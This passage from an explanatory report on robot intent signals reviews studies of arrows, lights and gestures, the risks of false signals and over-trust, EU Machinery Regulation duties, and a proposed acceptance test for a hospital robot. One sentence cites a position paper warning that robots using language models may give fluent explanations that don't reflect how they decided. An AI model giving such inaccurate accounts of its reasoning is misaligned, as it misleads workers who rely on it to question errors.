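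The signal must also come early enough for people to act. If a worker pushes a heavy cart at 1.3 metres per second, needs one second to react and then two metres to stop, the warning has to reach them when they are at least 3.3 metres away. At a blind corner, they can't see a light on the robot from that distance. The warehouse workers suggested a beacon at the end of the aisle or a sound before the robot emerges, and either could work there. They also wanted the robot to slow down or stop at these corners.

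The last choice is between motion and an added signal. People don't have to learn a code to read motion, and they can see it whenever they can see the robot. But legible motion needs space. Proteus is 80 centimetres wide, so in the narrowest aisles it has only 20 centimetres on each side and can hardly move over enough to show which side it will pass on. There it would need a light or a sound, or have to let people through first.

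### Comparing arrows, lights and gestures

Projected arrows and flashing lights are two common ways to show where a mobile robot is going. *Hey Robot, Which Way Are You Going?* (Hetherington, Croft and Van der Loos, 2021) compared them using videos of a robot that drove around an obstacle to a junction, then turned left or went straight on. The robot projected a green arrow on the floor in front of it or flashed an orange light on one side. Each signal could show the next metre of the robot's path, its direction after the junction, or one and then the other.

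In an online study, 229 people watched the videos and gave six ratings from 1 to 5, which were averaged into a score for social acceptability. When the robot went straight on, arrows scored higher than lights, whatever the signals showed. When it turned, arrows scored significantly higher only if both signals showed the immediate path. Arrows worked best for the immediate path, and lights were better at showing the direction after the junction.

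Lights did badly in the videos where the robot went straight on because, like a car's indicators, they stayed off at the junction when the robot wasn't going to turn. An unlit lamp can mean that the robot will go straight on, that it hasn't decided yet, or that the lamp is broken. An arrow pointing forward doesn't have this ambiguity.

Hetherington and Van der Loos also conclude that a robot without any signal was not socially acceptable. When the robot turned, it scored 0.9 points lower without a signal than with arrows, and 0.7 points lower than with lights. But three of the six statements that people rated were about the robot's communication, such as whether it was clear, so a robot that communicated nothing was likely to score low on them. Everyone also saw the videos without signals first, and the contrast may have raised the ratings of the later ones.

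The study provides little evidence about how quickly people understand either signal. The robot stopped at the junction for five seconds so that viewers could examine it, and viewers rated how clear its next movement was instead of predicting it. On a real pavement, sunlight could wash out the arrow, and a person or object could block it.

*Methods for Expressing Robot Intent for Human–Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspaces* (LeMasurier, Bejerano and colleagues, 2021) compared six ways for a robot to signal which arm it was about to move. Eighty-four people sorted coloured blocks at a shared table with Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. Three of the signals were small movements of the head, forearm or gripper, and three were lights, including a bracelet of LEDs near the gripper. Each participant saw one signal or none. When Baxter gave no signal, it paused before moving so that it wouldn't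 finish sooner than it did with a signal.

People noticed the signals. They rated how much they agreed that the robot was signalling its plan to move, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.8 with the bracelet, 5.0 with lights, 4.9 with movements and 2.9 with no signal. But they did not report a significantly better understanding of what the robot was doing. Differences in noticing and understanding explained almost none of the variation in how long people took.

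With only 12 people for each signal, the experiment could have missed moderate benefits. Participants may also have had little need for the signals in this task. The robot sorted only the yellow and orange blocks, and 17 participants said they had used the rules to work out where it was going. Knowing which arm will move also doesn't tell people which block it will pick up. A company that asked its workers only whether they had noticed a new signal would have judged these signals successful.

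Schreiter and colleagues compared lights with speech and gesture on a wheeled robot, both online and in a museum. Across both settings, 77 percent of answers were right when a small humanoid on top of the robot looked and pointed to the left and said that it was turning. Only 33 percent were right when a yellow light swept along the side of the base. For a request for attention, 85 percent were right with speech and gesture and 39 percent with lights. For an error, the figures were 91 and 77 percent. Lights probably did much better for errors than for turns because people already associate red light with something being wrong.

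The turn scores may overstate how well participants understood the signal. Participants only had to choose the answer that the robot was announcing a turn, without giving the direction. A pedestrian who knows that a robot will turn but not which way can still step into its path.

When something blocked the robot's way, the lights scored higher, but this may not mean that people understood them better. The correct answer was that the robot had reported an error, and 77 percent chose it with a pulsing red light, compared with 54 percent when the humanoid pointed at the obstacle and asked people to clear it. Someone who answered that the humanoid wanted attention was counted as wrong, despite having understood the request quite well. The robot also used the same red light for an internal failure, so people couldn't tell from it that they could help by moving the obstacle.

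Schreiter and colleagues recommend simple lights for the robot's status and richer signals for what it is about to do. That fits Cohen and colleagues' finding that viewers understood text and speech better than lights. But speech is often impractical in a noisy factory, and a visitor may not know the language. No signal is best everywhere, so a company has to test its choice where the robot will work.

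### How a signal can do harm

A signal that is usually right can be dangerous when it is wrong, because people may stop checking what the machine is doing. Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2022) tested this with automated vehicles in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*. In a virtual-reality simulator, 60 people each faced 50 crossings in front of approaching vehicles. Some of the vehicles had a display that came on when they were going to yield. In two crossings, the display came on but the vehicle didn't yield. The first time this happened, 35 percent of participants walked onto the road.

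People might be more careful in front of a real car, but even a much lower rate would matter on a busy street. If a display wrongly came on once in 10,000 encounters, it would fail 100 times in a million. At the simulator's rate, 35 people would then step in front of a vehicle that wasn't stopping. The display would still be worthwhile if it prevented more accidents than it caused, so a developer has to estimate both numbers.

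One option is to link the signal to the brakes, so that it comes on only when the vehicle is already slowing down. This prevents the vehicle from signalling a stop that it never begins, but gives no earlier warning than the motion itself. The earlier a signal comes, the more useful it is and the more likely the robot is to change its plan afterwards. In some of the videos made by Hetherington and Van der Loos, the robot's planned path kept changing and the lights flashed unexpectedly. In others, the robot started to turn before the signal showed it. A delivery robot could avoid some of these errors by keeping to the passing side it has signalled, unless it has to change course to avoid hitting someone.

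The wording of a signal also matters. "Stopping" describes what the robot is doing, so people can check it against the robot's movement. "Walk" is an instruction to pedestrians, and following it could be dangerous if the robot has not detected a cyclist coming up behind it.

#### Over-trust

People can also trust a robot too much even when it gives no false signal. In the experiment by LeMasurier and colleagues, 19 of the 84 participants believed that Baxter sensed them and worked around them. In fact, its arms followed fixed movements that did not respond to people. Thirteen of the 19 also said they had to work around the robot. One described its strategy as "trying not to get in my way" and added that the robot wasn't very good at this.

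These participants had evidence that the robot wasn't avoiding them and took it for clumsiness. They needed to know whether the robot could detect them. A signal of the robot's next movement may not correct this mistake, and could even reinforce it if people take the signal as a courtesy. LeMasurier and colleagues don't report whether the mistake was more common with a signal than without one, so the experiment doesn't show that signals caused it.

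*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* argues that a transparent robot can turn blind trust into justified trust, but it is a position paper with no experiment to support this. It also warns that robots using language models may give convincing explanations that don't reflect how they made a decision. A worker who hears a fluent reason for a robot's wrong turn may be less likely to question the turn.

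Another way to limit over-trust is to show when the robot is unsure. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, point out that a robot that makes every movement the same way can look more certain than it is. They designed arm movements to express five states, from confidence to hesitance and inactivity, by varying how the arm approached, paused and pulled back. People who watched videos of these movements chose the intended state more often than any other, which shows that they could recognise doubt in an arm's motion. Researchers would still have to test whether people then rely on the arm less when it is likely to be wrong.

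#### Too many signals

Proteus used motion, lights, sounds and eyes. The workers picked whichever signal made most sense to them, but felt uncomfortable not knowing what the others meant. An extra signal can therefore add to the uncertainty it is meant to reduce.

People are more likely to ignore a robot's signal when several robots share a space. Suppose ten robots beep whenever they come close to someone, and each beeps 20 times an hour. A person within earshot of all of them would hear a beep every 18 seconds on average, and nearly all the beeps would be meant for somebody else. That person would soon ignore the sound, even when it was meant for them.

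The mismatch rule helps here because it keeps the robot quiet when people already know what it will do. In the block-tower experiment by Biton and colleagues, messages that repeated what people could already see slowed them down. But a mostly silent robot has the unlit-lamp problem, so it needs a way to show that its signal is working, such as a steady dim light that brightens and flashes before a turn.

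#### Taking advantage of a robot that always yields

If a robot always gives way, people have little reason to wait for it. In the path-crossing experiment by Che and colleagues, bold walkers soon discovered that the robot would slow down for them. With one robot and one person, this costs a few seconds, but the delay grows quickly in a crowd. If people arrive at random at a rate of r per second and the robot needs a gap of t seconds to cross, then

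average wait = (e^(rt) − 1 − rt) ÷ r

In a corridor with 30 people a minute, r is 0.5 per second, and a robot that needs a four-second gap waits about 9 seconds on average. If people learn that the robot always stops, and so no longer slow down for it once it has set off, it might need a six-second gap to get across. The average wait would then rise to 32 seconds. A manager might respond by making the robot push in front of people, which those used to its yielding would not expect.

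A robot can get its turn without becoming dangerous. The Amazon workers thought that priority should depend on the load, so a robot with a heavy cart could go ahead of someone with empty hands while following the same rule as everyone else. It could still stop if the person kept walking.

A clear signal can also help, as the vibration did in Che and colleagues' experiment, but those participants had little time to test it. If the robot still stops for anyone who ignores the signal, people who pass it often may learn that they can ignore it. Any test of such a robot should therefore include frequent passers-by, because newcomers won't yet know this.

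### Training, slower speed and separation

Training can be quicker than redesigning the robot. Fraune and Knepper recommend it until the robot's motion improves, and again whenever an update changes how the robot moves. A trainer could explain in a minute what the robot can detect, and so correct the mistaken conclusion about the abrupt stop. But people don't always do what they have learned. Amazon trains workers to use voice and hand signals at intersections, and the researcher who worked a shift found that they rarely did. Training also can't help a visitor who meets the robot only once.

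Slowing the robot down gives everyone, including people with no training, more time to work out what it will do. If it slows down only where people have trouble reading it, it keeps most of its speed. For example, a robot that travels 60 metres at 1.3 metres per second takes 46 seconds. Halving its speed for the last three metres before each of four blind corners adds 9 seconds, while halving it for the whole trip adds 46. Slowing down doesn't show anyone which way the robot will turn, however.

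Keeping people and robots apart does the most to prevent collisions, because a fence works even when people are distracted and can't tell what the robot will do. They can also use the same space at different times, with robots restocking shelves after the day shift has gone home. But separation loses the benefits of sharing the space, and technicians still have to go inside the fence for repairs, when some of the worst accidents happen.

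Separating the robot from people is usually the better choice for a factory arm that never needs to hand anything to a person. In a hospital corridor, patients and visitors are always around, so slower speed and a simple signal make more sense. Training helps most where the same people work with the robot every day. A company can combine these measures but should try the cheap ones first, because once the robot slows down at the right corners, a signal may add little.

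### What the law and safety standards require

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will apply to machinery in the European Union from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive. Section 1.1.6 of its Annex III requires manufacturers to reduce the operator's discomfort, fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account a list of ergonomic principles. One principle covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt these machines to communicate their planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why".

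This duty is narrow. It doesn't seem to cover an arm that repeats a fixed program, because such an arm has no self-evolving behaviour. The annex defines operators as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine, which excludes a hospital visitor walking past a delivery robot and a worker who only shares an aisle with it. The text also sets no test for what counts as comprehensible.

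To protect bystanders, other sections require a machine that moves around autonomously to work in an enclosed zone, have devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment. It doesn't have to show passers-by which way it will turn. If a machine has warning devices, they must be unambiguous and easy to perceive, and the operator must be able to check at any time that they work.

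The regulation also requires manufacturers to first design hazards out as far as possible, then add protective measures such as guards, and then inform users about the risks that remain. So if the risk assessment shows that a guard is needed, a manufacturer can't install a light that signals the arm's next movement instead.

Two further provisions relate to loss of control. If an autonomous mobile machine has a remote supervisor, it must send information that gives the supervisor a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement, and alerts them to dangerous situations that require intervention. For any machine, the amount of information needed to control it must not overload the operator. A control room that shows every robot's full plan could meet the first requirement but fail the second.

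An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 obliges the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI systems to Annex III, to apply by 2 August 2028 (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). The amendment did not change section 1.1.6. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, confirms that the January 2027 date still stands. Companies may continue to sell machines that were lawfully on the market before then.

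Safety standards give designers little help choosing a signal. Bector and colleagues report that the requirements for shared workspaces in ISO 10218-2:2025, the current international standard for industrial robot applications, cover matters such as speed, distance from people and contact force, but don't specify how a robot should communicate its intent. Schreiter and colleagues make a similar point about ISO 10218 and ANSI/ITSDF B56.5-2019, an American standard for driverless industrial vehicles. A robot can therefore meet these requirements even if the people around it can't tell what it intends to do.

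### A short acceptance test

Neither the regulation nor the standards provide a pass mark, so a company has to set its own. If it wants to add a turn signal to a hospital delivery robot, for example, it can measure all four costs with the lamp comparison suggested earlier for anxiety. For the first two weeks, the lamp shows only that the power is on. After that, it gives the turn signal in alternate weeks. The robot's speed and routes stay the same throughout.

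The company should first check that people understand the signal by stopping the robot just before a junction and asking staff and visitors whether it will turn left, turn right or go straight on. If their answers are more accurate with the signal than without it, the company then compares the four costs.

| Cost | What to measure with and without the turn signal |
|---|---|
| Anxiety | Staff ratings of unease at the end of each shift, and how far people stay from the robot |
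| Lost time | Seconds that people hesitate at each meeting, wrong moves that someone has to undo, and deliveries per hour |
| Collision risk | Safety stops and sudden sidesteps per 100 meetings |
| Loss of control | Share of planted wrong turns that staff stop in time, and needless stops per 100 correct turns |

As with the robot arm's wrong picks earlier, a technician causes the wrong turns deliberately and with the staff's agreement, for example by sending the robot toward the wrong ward with an empty tray. These wrong turns have to be rare, so the last row will take the longest to fill in. Testing twenty wrong turns with the signal and twenty without would reliably reveal only a large improvement, such as an increase from half of them being stopped in time to nine in ten.

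The company should also test what happens when the signal is wrong. Volunteers who have used the signal for several weeks walk toward the robot in a closed-off corridor. The robot moves very slowly, and a technician holds a stop button. On one of many passes, the lamp shows a left turn and the robot goes right. The number of volunteers who step into its path shows how much they rely on the lamp instead of watching the robot's motion.

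Before taking the first measurement, the company should write down which results would justify keeping the lamp. It might require a clear improvement in the problem that prompted the change, with no increase in safety stops or in wrong turns that people miss. If hesitation falls by half a second but half the volunteers follow the false signal into the robot's path, the lamp isn't ready for the ward.
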